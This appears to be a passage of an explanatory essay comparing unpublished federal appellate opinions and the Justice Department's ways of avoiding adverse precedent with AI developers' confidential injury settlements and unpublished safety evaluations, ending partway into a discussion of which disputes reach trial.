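# Confidential settlements and unpublished safety findings at AI developers, compared with court decisions that set no precedent

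## Precedent and the court decisions that do not create it

A court in the United States can decide a case without setting a precedent. The federal appeals courts do so in about six of every seven cases they decide, by issuing opinions that bind no later court. The parties to a lawsuit can also end it themselves with a settlement, and if they agree to keep it secret, outsiders may never learn the terms or the facts behind the dispute. Companies that develop artificial intelligence can settle injury claims in this way, and they do not necessarily publish the results of safety tests on their own products. The question is whether these settlements and tests are creating a record that regulators need and cannot see. It is easy to misapply the comparison with court decisions that set no precedent, because those decisions are usually public.

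### Precedent and settlement

A precedent is a court ruling that counts in later cases. Lawyers call it binding if a later court must follow it, and persuasive if the court may choose whether to.

Whether a ruling sets precedent depends largely on which court made it. Federal trials take place in district courts, and a district judge's ruling decides the case at hand but binds no other judge, even in the same courthouse. The loser can appeal, usually to one of twelve regional courts of appeals, which lawyers call circuits. (A thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, has a specialised docket, and most of the statistics below exclude it.) A panel of three judges reviews the ruling for error. If the panel publishes its opinion, that opinion binds every district court in the region and later panels of the same circuit. The Supreme Court sits above the circuits, but it decided only 68 argued cases in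 each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), so the circuits' decisions are final on most questions of federal law.

A settlement produces none of this, because it is a contract in which the claimant gives up the claim, normally for money, and the court closes the case without deciding who was right. The complaint and other filings made before the deal generally stay on the public docket, but the parties can agree to keep the terms confidential, and sometimes the underlying facts as well. A company that expects many similar lawsuits, which lawyers call a repeat player, has a reason to settle that a one-time claimant lacks. A ruling that would hurt it in future cases, known as an adverse precedent, may cost it far more than the current claim. The US Justice Department, which is in court constantly, has the same incentive.

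A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; state laws define the category by the amount of computing used in training. In a safety evaluation, the developer or an outside group tests what a model can do or tends to do in order to judge its risks. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a published document that reports selected safety evaluations. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a narrower category, the critical safety incident.

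### How an opinion becomes unpublished

The word "unpublished" dates from when law reports were printed. It now means the judges have chosen not to make a decision binding precedent. Anyone can read most of these opinions online.

After the written arguments are in and before any judge has voted, the court sorts its appeals into those that will get oral argument and those that the judges will decide on paper. In the year to 30 September 2025, only 23.8% of decisions on the merits (decisions about the substance of an appeal, as opposed to a missed deadline or an unpaid fee) followed oral argument, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-10*. For the rest, staff attorneys commonly draft the decision and the judges approve it, as the law professor Merritt McAlister describes in *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (2023).

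The judges then settle the outcome and the form. They follow their own circuit's rule on publication, since no national rule sets the criteria. Kagan, Gill and Marouf (2018), in *Invisible Adjudication in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, reproduce the seven tests of the Ninth Circuit, the largest. A panel there should publish if its decision does any one of the following:

- makes, changes or clarifies a rule of federal law
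- points to a rule that courts seem to have overlooked
- criticises existing law
- deals with an issue of unique interest or real public importance
- reviews a case in which the lower court or agency published its own opinion, unless the panel sees no need
- follows a reversal or remand by the Supreme Court
- comes with a separate opinion whose author asks for publication.

Other circuits have different rules. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *Is Unpublished Unequal?*, compared all the rules and found that the Eleventh Circuit leaves every opinion unpublished unless a majority of the panel votes to publish it, the First leans towards publication, and the Eighth gives its judges no criteria. In five circuits a single panel judge can secure publication; in most of the others the whole panel decides. Under any of these rules, the judges are deciding whether they think an opinion should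 be law. They do not have to explain their decision, and Varsava notes in *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status* (2024) that courts give no reasons for it.

A panel's unpublished decision ends the case for the parties, just as a published one would. But the decision does not appear in the *Federal Reporter*, the series that collects the circuits' binding opinions, and a later panel facing the same question may decide it differently. The Supreme Court is unlikely to review an unpublished decision. Brown and colleagues report that it agreed to review thirty-one unpublished appellate decisions between 2018 and 2021.

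Several circuits let a party ask the panel to publish an opinion it first issued as unpublished. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, made such a request successfully in the Eleventh Circuit in 2014. Richard Posner, a longtime Seventh Circuit judge, thought this practice favored government agencies, insurers and railways, which can read unpublished opinions systematically and ask courts to publish the ones they like. An ordinary litigant has no reason to do the same.

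### From the 1964 resolution to Rule 32.1

Before the Second World War the circuits published nearly all their final decisions. Then the number of appeals began to climb. In 1964 the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal judiciary, resolved that judges should publish only opinions "of general precedential value", and in 1972 it asked each circuit for a publication plan. It chose not to impose a common standard because it thought the circuits could experiment and learn from one another, and their approaches still differ.

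Many circuits went further and adopted no-citation rules, which barred lawyers from mentioning an unpublished opinion to the court that had written it. By the early 2000s, ten of the thirteen circuits forbade or discouraged such citations. The rules were meant to let judges write orders quickly, without worrying that someone would quote them back later, and to keep lawyers without access to unpublished opinions from losing to lawyers who had it. They also led to absurd situations in which lawyers could not mention that the same court had already decided a nearly identical case, even if everyone in the courtroom knew it.

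In August 2000, in the tax refund case *Anastasoff v. United States*, a panel of the Eighth Circuit declared unconstitutional the circuit's own rule that some of its decisions were not precedent. Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts "the judicial power", and the panel reasoned that the framers had understood that power to include a duty to follow past decisions. In the panel's view, a court that declared in advance that a decision would not be precedent was claiming a power the Constitution had not granted.

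The only appellate ruling that every decision must be a precedent lasted a few months. The taxpayer had lost on the merits and asked the full court to rehear the case. The government then agreed to pay her claim for a tax refund in full. That left nothing to decide, so the full court vacated the panel's opinion, cancelling the judgment and its force as precedent.

A year later the Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *Hart v. Massanari*. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that the idea that a single decision binds later courts dated from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, too late for the framers to have written it into Article III. He considered choosing which decisions should become law part of a judge's job. If lawyers could cite everything, he argued, judges would have to treat each short order as a miniature opinion and would have less time for the opinions that mattered. The *Anastasoff*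 panel thought a decision was binding because a court had made it, while the *Hart* panel thought it was binding because the court had chosen to make it so.

The Supreme Court never resolved the conflict. Instead, in 2006, the judiciary adopted Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1, which bars circuits from prohibiting or restricting the citation of unpublished federal decisions issued on or after 1 January 2007. The drafting committee called the rule "extremely limited". It leaves each circuit free to decide what to publish and how much weight to give unpublished decisions, and every circuit still treats them as non-binding.

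Opponents of the rule had warned that courts would almost stop writing unpublished opinions once lawyers could cite them. The share of opinions that were unpublished dipped for a while and then resumed rising. According to U.S. Courts' *Table 2.5*, it was 68.4% in 1990, 81.6% in 2005 and 87.0% in both 2015 and 2020. In the year to September 2025 it was 85.9%, and U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* shows a range from 61.9% in the First Circuit to 92.2% in the Ninth.

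### Which decisions go unpublished, and which go missing

Publication rates differ widely between kinds of litigant. Brown and colleagues used data from the judiciary's research arm on 419,784 appeals that the circuits resolved between 2008 and 2018. They also read and coded a random sample of more than 1,400 unpublished opinions from six circuits. The circuits published opinions in 16.2% of all appeals, but in only 2.1% of those brought by people without a lawyer.

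| Type of appeal, 2008–2018 | Share with a published opinion |
|---|---|
| All civil appeals | 17.4% |
| Civil rights claims by prisoners | 3.5% |
| Appeals from the Board of Immigration Appeals | 6.3% |
| Civil cases the United States had brought as plaintiff | 37.9% |
| Securities and commodities cases | 49.0% |
| Environmental cases | 59% |

These figures are descriptive, and Brown and colleagues did not control for overlaps between the categories (many prisoners have no lawyer, for instance) or claim a causal link. Some of the gap surely reflects weak or poorly argued appeals. Even so, the law on prison conditions develops from far fewer binding decisions per dispute than securities law does.

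Brown and colleagues also counted the words in nearly 600,000 unpublished opinions available online. From 2010 onwards, unpublished opinions averaged about a fifth of the length of published ones. McAlister's 2023 study of more than 11,000 hand-coded decisions from a single six-month period found that decisions given to appellants without lawyers were about half as long as those given to appellants with lawyers, even after allowing for the outcome, publication status and oral argument.

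Many unpublished opinions are missing from the commercial databases that lawyers use, although scholars long took some comfort in believing that all of them were available. *Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) compared the number of merits decisions that the circuits reported to the judiciary's administrative office with the number in Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law for the same period. Of roughly 34,000 decisions in one twelve-month period, nearly 10,000, or about 27%, were absent. In some years the shortfall reached 40%. Representatives of Westlaw and Lexis had told McAlister that their coverage was essentially complete.

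The cause seems to be clerical. The databases take most of their material from the courts' free websites, which carry a decision if the court classes it as an "opinion". If the court issues it as a "judgment" instead, it may be available only on PACER, the judiciary's electronic docket system. PACER charges for most documents and cannot search their text, so readers have to know that a decision exists to find it.

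McAlister's example is *Jones v. Gelb*, from 2017. Antonio Jones, a prisoner without a lawyer, alleged that an officer had repeatedly pepper-sprayed him while he sat on the ground in full restraints. The trial court granted the officer qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The First Circuit vacated that ruling and said that a jury could find the officer had acted maliciously. Prisoners rarely win such appeals. Because qualified immunity depends on what earlier courts have held, the next prisoner to sue over similar treatment would want to cite this decision, but it was in none of the three databases.

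The 27% figure is an estimate. McAlister concedes that the two counts do not measure exactly the same thing, and Rantanen (2022), in *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit*, identifies the reliance on summary tables as a limitation. The later hand-coded study partly answers that objection because it identified the missing decisions individually. More than 5,000 of them gave reasons, and 85% of those involved prisoners, criminal defendants, immigrants without secure status or other marginalised litigants.

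Kagan and colleagues had already come across the problem in immigration law while working on a different study, for which they had drawn 1,646 immigration appeals, filed in eleven circuits between 2009 and 2012, from PACER. Westlaw had almost none of the substantive decisions, and Lexis lacked nearly half of those from the Ninth Circuit, which hears more immigration cases than any other. PACER restricted many of the documents to the parties. The sample cannot yield a national average, and immigration cases may be unusual. But the federal government was a party to all of these appeals, so the Justice Department could in principle consult every decision, including those that lawyers for later immigrants could not see.

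Grunwald (2018), in *Strategic Publication*, argues that some judges withhold publication to avoid a dissent. A dissent makes it much more likely that the full circuit or the Supreme Court will step in, so the majority may give up the precedent if the potential dissenter accepts the result. Grunwald tested this on the Third Circuit by comparing panels of different political make-up. Panels of three Republican appointees published 43% more often than panels of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee, and many individual Republican appointees published less when a Democratic appointee sat with them. Panels with a Democratic majority showed little sign of the same pattern. Grunwald suggests this is because Democratic appointees held most of the circuit's active seats for nearly all of the period, so a Democratic majority had less to fear from a rehearing, but the data could not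 test that. The study covers only one circuit, and a statistical pattern does not prove that judges made such deals. Patricia Wald, a former chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, gave a more direct account when she wrote of "wily would-be dissenters" who accept a result they dislike provided it does not become precedent.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* made the practice notorious. White firefighters sued the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because of racial disparities in the scores. After more than an hour of oral argument, a Second Circuit panel that included Sonia Sotomayor, now a Supreme Court justice, disposed of the appeal in an unpublished order whose decision was 162 words long. The order was public from the day it was issued, but José Cabranes, another judge of the same court, learned of it by chance from a local newspaper. He called for a vote on rehearing. The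 court voted seven to six against it, but his dissent drew attention, and in 2009 the Supreme Court took the case and reversed. Sotomayor has said that existing precedent already answered the legal questions.

### The judges' defence

Judges who defend the system make three main arguments, and the evidence treats them unequally.

Workload convincingly explains how the practice of issuing unpublished decisions arose, but is a weaker explanation for why it persists. Litigants filed 3,899 appeals in the regional circuits in 1960 and 65,418 in 2005, while the number of judgeships rose only from 68 to 167, so the load grew from about 57 filings per judge to about 392. Kozinski told Congress that an unpublished disposition might take a few hours, while a published opinion usually takes days or weeks and sometimes months. Filings had fallen to 41,824 by 2025, according to U.S. Courts, even though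 that figure includes miscellaneous cases that were not counted before 2014, but publication did not recover. The circuits decided about 21,000 cases on the merits in 1990 and published opinions in some 6,600 of them. In 2025 they decided about 24,300 and published opinions in roughly 3,400. The cases may have become harder or more repetitive, but caseload alone cannot explain why judges now publish about half as many opinions as they did in 1990.

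The data are mixed on the next argument, that most appeals are routine and would add nothing to the law. Judges clearly do publish more often in weightier cases. Brown and colleagues found published opinions in 62% of habeas corpus appeals (challenges to the lawfulness of imprisonment) that involved the death penalty, against 4.7% of prisoners' habeas appeals overall. They also found them in 46% of reversals and only 16% of affirmances. Still, more than half of reversals had no published opinion, and these are hard to call routine because the trial judge and the appeals panel disagreed. Cases from prisoners, immigrants and people without lawyers don't fully explain the low publication rate either, since 70% of the remaining appeals also ended without a published opinion.

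Finally, judges say that careless law is worse than no law. Boyce Martin, a Sixth Circuit judge, warned against muddying the law with "a needless torrent of published opinions". No dataset can settle this argument, but few people would want a three-paragraph order, drafted by a staff attorney from thin briefs, to bind the courts of several states. But a panel judges the value of one case at a time. Ten small appeals about the same prison clinic might together show a problem that none shows alone, and the tenth panel may not know about the other nine. William Richman and William Reynolds, who studied these opinions for three decades, called this the cumulative effect of precedent.

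Even if all three arguments are sound, they justify only making a decision non-binding and perhaps keeping it short. They don't justify leaving decisions off a free website, since posting them would take no judge any extra time. As a remedy, McAlister proposes that courts post every final decision a judge issues.

### What can be missing, and for whom

A court decision can lack authority, reasons or visibility, and it can lack one without lacking the others. The ordinary unpublished opinion is not binding, but it gives at least short reasons and anyone can look it up. In the year to September 2025, the regional circuits issued 1,157 unpublished decisions without comment, 995 of them in the Eighth Circuit. A reader of these decisions can learn who won but not why. *Jones v. Gelb* gave reasons, but lawyers could not find it. Kagan and colleagues point out that the court that oversees foreign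 intelligence surveillance has produced secret precedents, which have authority but are not visible to the public. A confidential settlement has no authority as law and gives no reasons, and its terms are secret. A safety evaluation never has legal authority, so the relevant questions about test results are whether the developer explains them and who gets to see them.

The word "who" needs the same care, because regulators, litigants and the public find things out in different ways. An agency with the power to demand documents may be able to read a settlement that the next claimant's lawyer cannot get. A claimant may obtain internal test results through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but under a court order that forbids showing them to anyone else, including the agency. A member of the public may learn of an incident from a newspaper, as Judge Cabranes learned of *Ricci*,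 before either the agency or the claimant does.

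## How the US Justice Department avoids unfavourable rulings

Judges decide whether an opinion becomes precedent, but a party to the case can sometimes stop them from writing one. The US government, usually represented by the Justice Department, has more chances to do this than anyone else. In 1982 it was a party to more than 75,000 of the 206,193 new cases in the federal district courts, and to just under 30% of civil appeals, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984).

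### Why the rule can matter more than the case

The law professor Marc Galanter explained the incentive in a 1974 essay that made "repeat player" a standard term. An agency might face 1,000 pending claims of $50,000 each, all of which depend on how courts read one sentence of a statute. Settling one claim costs $50,000, but if an appeals court adopts the claimant's reading, the agency owes $50 million. Even if the agency puts the chance of that at only 10%, its expected loss from going to judgment is $5 million, 100 times the value of the claim. The claimant has only one case and will usually take the money. The agency has good reason to keep litigating the cases it expects to win, so over time court rulings will tend to favour it.

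The government is also freer than private companies to reargue an issue it has lost. Collateral estoppel generally prevents a party that loses an issue in court from arguing it again with the same opponent. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let new opponents use the doctrine too, under certain conditions, so a company that loses an issue to one plaintiff may be unable to contest it against the next. In *Mendoza*, the Court unanimously refused to apply that extension to the federal government.

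Sergio Mendoza was a doctor in the Philippine Commonwealth Army during the Second World War. A wartime law let foreign soldiers like him become US citizens on easier terms if they applied by the end of 1946, but for nine months the government had no official in the Philippines who could naturalise them. In 1975, in a case brought by 68 other Filipino veterans, a federal district court in California held that the government had not justified this gap. The government did not pursue an appeal. When Mendoza applied in 1978, the lower courts said the earlier loss prevented the government from defending the gap again.

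Justice William Rehnquist gave several reasons for reversing the lower courts. Binding the government to its first loss on a legal question would stop the law from developing, and the Supreme Court prefers to let several appeals courts consider a hard question before it takes it up. The Solicitor General, the Department official who decides which losses to appeal, would have to appeal every loss. Rehnquist also thought a new administration could properly take a different view from the last.

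The government can lose an issue to one person and keep arguing it against everyone else until a published appellate opinion stops it in one circuit or the Supreme Court stops it everywhere. It cannot reopen the case it lost, but a district court loss has little effect beyond that case, so its lawyers have much more reason to worry about appeals.

### Settling, and declining to appeal

It is hard to prove that the government settled a case to avoid a ruling. The Department tells its lawyers to weigh cost and litigation risk, which easily covers the risk of a bad precedent. The timing of a settlement is sometimes suggestive, however. *A Department Untethered* (Kranz, 2026), a paper from Harvard Law School's environmental law programme, describes the suit that President Trump, two of his sons and the family business brought against the Internal Revenue Service in January 2026, seeking at least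 $10 billion over a leak of their tax returns. Federal courts can hear only genuine disputes, and the judge asked whether a president could really oppose an agency he directs. She appointed six outside lawyers to help her decide. Two days before the parties' briefs on the question were due, the Trumps moved to drop the suit, and the administration announced a settlement that included a fund of nearly $1.8 billion for people who said the previous administration had used the government against them.

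This example is odd because a ruling that the dispute was not genuine would have hurt both sides, while in an ordinary settlement only one side fears the precedent.

The Justice Department can avoid an unfavourable appellate ruling with even less effort by not appealing. In the case of the 68 Filipino veterans, the government appealed, but a new administration withdrew the appeal in November 1977. The new head of the immigration service had recommended this as part of "a course of compassion and amnesty". The government later began appealing similar cases, except those of veterans who had applied before the withdrawal. Nothing in the Supreme Court's account suggests that officials dropped the 1977 appeal because they feared a precedent, but the withdrawal meant that the Ninth Circuit made no ruling and the government was free to fight Mendoza on the same issue.

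### Asking a court to cancel its ruling

If a court has already ruled, a party can ask for vacatur, which cancels the judgment. The usual ground is that the dispute has become moot, meaning a court has nothing left to decide.

The practice takes its name from *United States v. Munsingwear* (1950). The government had sued a clothing maker for breaking price controls and lost. While its appeal was pending, the government lifted the controls, and the appeals court dismissed the appeal as moot. The government never asked the court to vacate the judgment, so the Supreme Court held that the judgment still blocked the government's remaining claim. The Court pointed out that vacatur had been available.

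A party that loses and then settles usually cannot get the same relief. In *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994), a bankruptcy dispute between private parties, the company that lost in the appeals court settled while the case was before the Supreme Court, then asked the justices to vacate the ruling. They unanimously refused. The Court reasoned that the company had chosen to give up its chance of reversing the judgment when it settled, and that the parties could not dispose of a precedent by agreement because precedents are valuable to the whole legal community. The Court allowed for vacatur in "exceptional circumstances", but an agreement between the parties to seek it does not qualify.

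The limit matters less if the winner ends the dispute. In *Azar v. Garza* (2018), a pregnant teenager in immigration custody won an order from the full D.C. Circuit allowing her to get an abortion. She had the abortion the next morning, before the government could ask the Supreme Court to intervene. The justices later vacated the order at the Department's request. In *Anastasoff*, the government had won, and it ended the case by paying the refund. A vacated opinion usually remains in the law reports, but no court has to follow it.

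More recently the government obtained vacatur without any claim that the case was moot. The Department had defended energy-efficiency rules for gas furnaces and water heaters, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in November 2025. Industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. By then the government had decided that the rules rested on a legal error, and it asked the justices to vacate the ruling it had won. The Court did so on 8 June 2026 without explanation. Kranz recounts the case in a later Notice & Comment post, *DOJ's Litigation Norms Under Pressure*, and notes that the government tells the Court about twice a term that a lower court wrongly ruled in its favour, though more often because of a mistake than a change of policy.

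### Dismissing whistleblower suits

The Department's clearest written statement about avoiding precedent is about cases that private parties bring. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knows of a fraud on the federal government can sue in the government's name and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The complaint stays under seal while the Department decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A whistleblower with weak evidence can then lose an appeal and create a precedent that weakens the government's own fraud cases.

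In a January 2018 memo, Michael Granston, who ran the Department's civil fraud section, told its lawyers to consider dismissing such suits. He warned that cases without substantial merit "can generate adverse decisions" that make the law harder to enforce (quoted in Stoltzfus, 2018). The memo's main advice is now in the Justice Manual, the Department's handbook for its lawyers. The relevant chapter, *Commercial Litigation*, calls dismissal a tool to "advance the government's interests, preserve limited resources, and avoid adverse precedent".

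The Manual then lists seven grounds for dismissal, none of which mentions precedent. The original memo's fourth ground included the risk of unfavourable precedent, according to *Department of Justice Memorandum Provides Guidance for Evaluating Dismissal of Qui Tam*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The Manual's version of that ground refers only to protecting the Department's "litigation prerogatives". But the list is not exhaustive, and the sentence introducing it still names adverse precedent as something to avoid.

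The Department used the power more after the memo. Bloomberg Law's *Consequences of DOJ's Granston Memo* counts one or two motions to dismiss a year before it and at least 24 in the two years after. Whistleblowers and the government were filing 600 to 700 new cases a year at the time. In December 2018 the Department moved to dismiss eleven near-identical suits against 38 defendants in seven jurisdictions. A company formed to bring the suits claimed that drug makers' support services for patients and doctors were illegal kickbacks. Freedman and Keller, in *DOJ Follows Through on a 2018 New Years' Resolution*, report that the Department cited its resources, its healthcare policies and the weakness of the allegations. Litigating eleven weak versions of one theory in seven jurisdictions also seems likely to produce bad precedent, but the reported reasons did not include that risk.

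Freedman and Keller also describe a case in which the threat of dismissal may have helped keep the Supreme Court from deciding a legal question. The justices had asked the Solicitor General whether they should review a Ninth Circuit ruling about when a false statement is important enough to count as fraud. He agreed with the whistleblower on the legal point, but told the Court that the Department would dismiss the suit if it went back to the trial court. The Court declined to take the case in January 2019.

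The power can also end good cases. Gwen Thrower accused her former employer, Academy Mortgage, of obtaining federal insurance for ineligible loans. The Department moved to dismiss her suit in 2017 because of the burden on government staff. Judge Edward Chen refused, finding that the Department had only partly investigated her original complaint and had apparently not investigated her amended one. *Government Touts $38.5M Recovery in Case it Argued 'Never Should Have Proceeded'* (Casady, 2022) reports that no judge had denied such a motion before. Academy settled in 2022 for $38.5 million, and the Department publicised the recovery.

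Judges now have less freedom to do what Chen did. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources, Inc.* (2023), the Department had declined to join a suit about alleged overbilling of Medicare. After years of discovery, it decided that the burden of the case outweighed its likely value and moved to dismiss it. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the government can dismiss a whistleblower's suit only if it has joined the case, but that it can join late if it has good cause. The ordinary rule on voluntary dismissal then applies, so the whistleblower gets notice and a chance for a hearing, but the government should win in all but the most exceptional cases. Avoiding precedent was not the issue in *Polansky*, but under its standard a judge is unlikely to stop a dismissal if the Department can offer a plausible reason based on cost.

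The latest instructions, *Accelerating Review and Enhancing Enforcement in Benefits Fraud Matters* (Shumate, 2026), cover fraud on federally funded benefits programmes run by the states. Department lawyers must now decide within 120 days whether to let the whistleblower proceed, investigate further or dismiss. One reason for letting a whistleblower proceed is that the scheme is "not novel or complex". Shumate presents this as a way to save resources, but it should also keep more of the new legal questions under the Department's control.

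### *Magner v. Gallagher*

In the early 2000s the city of St. Paul, Minnesota, began a tough campaign of housing inspections and cited landlords for violations such as torn screens and rats in a bathtub. The landlords sued, arguing that the campaign disproportionately hurt their tenants, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. This is a disparate-impact claim, which depends on a policy's effects and does not require proof of intent to discriminate. In November 2011 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, and scheduled argument for 29 February 2012.

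The appeals courts that had considered the question had accepted these claims, so the Department had much more to lose than to gain from Supreme Court review. Thomas Perez, who led its Civil Rights Division, called disparate impact the "lynchpin" of civil rights enforcement. But he could not settle the case, because the United States was not a party to it.

Perez could offer to keep the Department out of a whistleblower suit against the city. Fredrick Newell, a minister and small-business owner, had sued in 2009, accusing St. Paul of falsely certifying that it met the conditions for tens of millions of dollars in federal development funds. *DOJ's Quid Pro Quo with St. Paul* (2013), a report by Republican staff of three congressional committees, describes the deal that followed. Government lawyers had spent two years on Newell's case and recommended joining it, calling it a "particularly egregious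 example of false certifications". In late November 2011 the city's outside lawyer told Perez about the suit, and the two sides began discussing a trade. Perez asked the federal housing department to reconsider its support for Newell, and it did. In early February he flew to St. Paul to meet the mayor. The Department then declined to join Newell's suit and agreed to stay out of a second one, and the city withdrew its Supreme Court appeal on 10 February. The Washington Examiner's *Thomas Perez Makes a Deal*, a critical account, estimates that cases are dropped this close to argument perhaps once a term.

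The congressional staff accused Perez of sacrificing a claim worth up to $200 million, telling career lawyers to leave *Magner* out of their written reasons, and insisting that nobody write the deal down. Their report came out while the Senate was considering his nomination as labor secretary. Two House subcommittees then held a hearing, published as *DOJ's Quid Pro Quo with St. Paul* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2013).

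According to The Washington Times (2013), the Department and congressional Democrats replied that Perez had done nothing wrong, unethical or unusual. The administration said Newell's case was weak and that the government had given up nothing. The staff report raises the question of why, in that case, the city would abandon an appeal it expected to win. St. Paul said it withdrew because a victory could damage civil rights enforcement across the country. That may have been sincere, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2013) quoted an internal Department document according to which the government had declined to join Newell's suit "in exchange for" the withdrawal.

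*Statement of Stephen Gillers* (2013) offers the more persuasive defence. Gillers, a professor of legal ethics at New York University, assumed for the sake of argument that Newell had a good case and that the government would have joined it but for the deal. He still found no breach of any ethics rule, because the government was a single client with two interests, recovering money and keeping the Supreme Court from deciding the question on unfavourable facts, and it could pursue only one. He took no position on whether Perez had chosen well. Much of the harm fell on Newell, whose suit a judge later dismissed because the allegations were already public. That obstacle would not have applied if the government had taken over the case.

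In 2013 the Supreme Court accepted another case on the question, from Mount Holly, New Jersey, but the parties settled that one too, weeks before argument. In 2014 it accepted a third, about how Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the justices held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act does allow disparate-impact claims. They also made such claims harder to win by requiring plaintiffs to show that a particular policy caused the disparity.

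The deal delayed a ruling by a little over three years, and the ruling Perez had feared never came. The same nine justices were on the Court in 2012 and 2015. Perez may have misjudged them, or the better facts of the Texas case may have won the deciding vote. He could remove only one case, and the Department did not control all the other cases in which people were litigating the same question.

### What remains visible

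A federal regulation, 28 CFR 50.23, makes it Justice Department policy not to sign confidential civil settlements and not to seek or support the sealing of settlement documents. The Department's *General Civil Settlement Principles* (2018) repeats the policy and says exceptions should be "rare". So when the Department settles to avoid a precedent, other litigants and the public can usually still read the terms, which they cannot do with a confidential settlement between private parties.

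The policy covers documents, however, and the St. Paul deal produced no written agreement to disclose. Newell's complaint was also under seal while the two sides negotiated. The city publicly withdrew its appeal in February 2012, but the details of what it had received in return emerged only through a congressional investigation.

The Department has been less open about the cases it decides than about those it litigates. Its Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the decisions of immigration judges, decides tens of thousands of cases a year and has traditionally designated only a few dozen as precedent. For years it did not post most of the others online. The New York Legal Assistance Group, which represents immigrants, complained that government lawyers could consult and cite these decisions while its own lawyers could not. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires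 agencies to post their final opinions online without waiting for a request.

A district judge dismissed the suit, ruling that courts could not order an agency to post documents for everyone. In *NYLAG v. BIA* (2021) the Second Circuit disagreed and revived it. The D.C. Circuit had taken a narrower view in 2017, allowing courts to order disclosure only to the person suing. The parties in *NYLAG* settled in 2022, and the Board of Immigration Appeals agreed to post nearly all its new decisions within six months, along with several years of older ones. Unpublished decisions still do not bind the Board in later cases, but an immigrant's lawyer can now look for a pattern in them.

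### Settlement norms since 2025

Much of the restraint on the Department comes from custom. Kranz traces its norms on settlement through the Justice Manual and memos from administrations of both parties. Under these norms, the Department should settle in the public interest, only with a real opponent and only over the matter in dispute. It should rarely change its legal position, and it should not limit the next administration's choices. Courts review consent decrees, which are settlements that a judge turns into an order, but they usually have no say over ordinary settlements.

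Kranz argues that the second Trump administration has repeatedly broken these norms. In several of her examples, officials sought a binding result that their predecessors might have avoided. Florida had sued over a Biden-era policy of releasing some migrants while their immigration cases continued. The new administration also opposed the policy and could have dropped it, but in early 2026 it agreed to a consent decree that declares the policy unlawful and bars the government from adopting a similar one for 15 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending its own rule on climate disclosures but still asked the Eighth Circuit to rule on it, hoping for a decision that would limit future commissions. The court refused and told the agency to defend the rule or change it through the normal process. The D.C. Circuit also declined a request from the Environmental Protection Agency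 to cancel an air pollution standard that the agency had earlier defended.

Kranz chose these examples to show departures from the norms and does not claim to measure how common they are. Earlier administrations were also accused of arranging friendly lawsuits to get policies they wanted. It is hard to check how often political appointees overrule career lawyers on settlements, because the Department does not publish the lawyers' recommendations.

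## The view that AI developers are building up a hidden record of outcomes

A private company can avoid an unfavourable ruling in many of the ways the Justice Department can, and no policy stops it from keeping settlement terms secret. Proponents of the hidden-record view argue that AI developers do this with injury claims and also withhold many safety findings, and that the two practices reinforce each other. On this view, a developer uses its internal tests to help judge which claims it would probably lose, then settles those claims confidentially before a jury can see the tests. Courts then decide the weaker claims, and their rulings make the product look safer than the developer knows it is.

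### Matching the practices

| Practice in court | What it lacks | Developer's counterpart | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished opinion | Authority | Internal safety decision that guides later ones | Visibility, and so reasons |
| Settlement to avoid adverse precedent | Authority and reasons | Settlement of an injury claim before trial or appeal | Authority and reasons, plus visibility if it is confidential |
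| Decision missing from legal databases | Visibility | Safety evaluation left out of a system card | Visibility, and sometimes reasons |

The comparison with unpublished opinions is the least exact. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, and managers release it anyway. When the next model scores 0.9%, staff can argue that this is acceptable because the earlier model was released with a higher rate. The earlier decision works as a precedent inside the company, although nobody outside can read it. An unpublished opinion is nearly the opposite, because it is usually public but not binding. The old practice of the Board of Immigration Appeals is a closer match, because government lawyers could cite decisions that immigrants' lawyers could not find.

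Settlements match better, except that the Justice Department normally lets the public read its terms.

An evaluation missing from a system card resembles a court decision missing from Westlaw. McAlister could estimate how many decisions were missing because the circuits report how many they make. But outsiders generally have no such total for a developer's evaluations, so they cannot tell how much a system card leaves out.

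### Which disputes reach a judgment

A repeat player can tilt the law by choosing which cases to settle, even if no judge is biased. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) gives an example from Stewart Macaulay's research on car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a federal good-faith law. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, to get a favourable interpretation for future cases. It could settle with any dealer who had strong facts. Macaulay concluded that manufacturers were "free to control the cases the court would see".

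A decade later, Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, gave a general theory of why the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), set out its logic. The two sides settle if some payment would leave both better off than a trial. They go to trial only if the claimant is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant, which happens when

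*P*ₚ − *P*<sub>d</sub> > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

Here *P*ₚ and *P*<sub>d</sub> are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the claimant's chance of winning, *C* is the combined cost of a trial, *S* is the combined cost of settling, and *J* is the award. If a trial would cost the two sides $1.5 million more than a settlement and the award would be $10 million, their estimates must differ by more than 15 percentage points for the case to go to trial.

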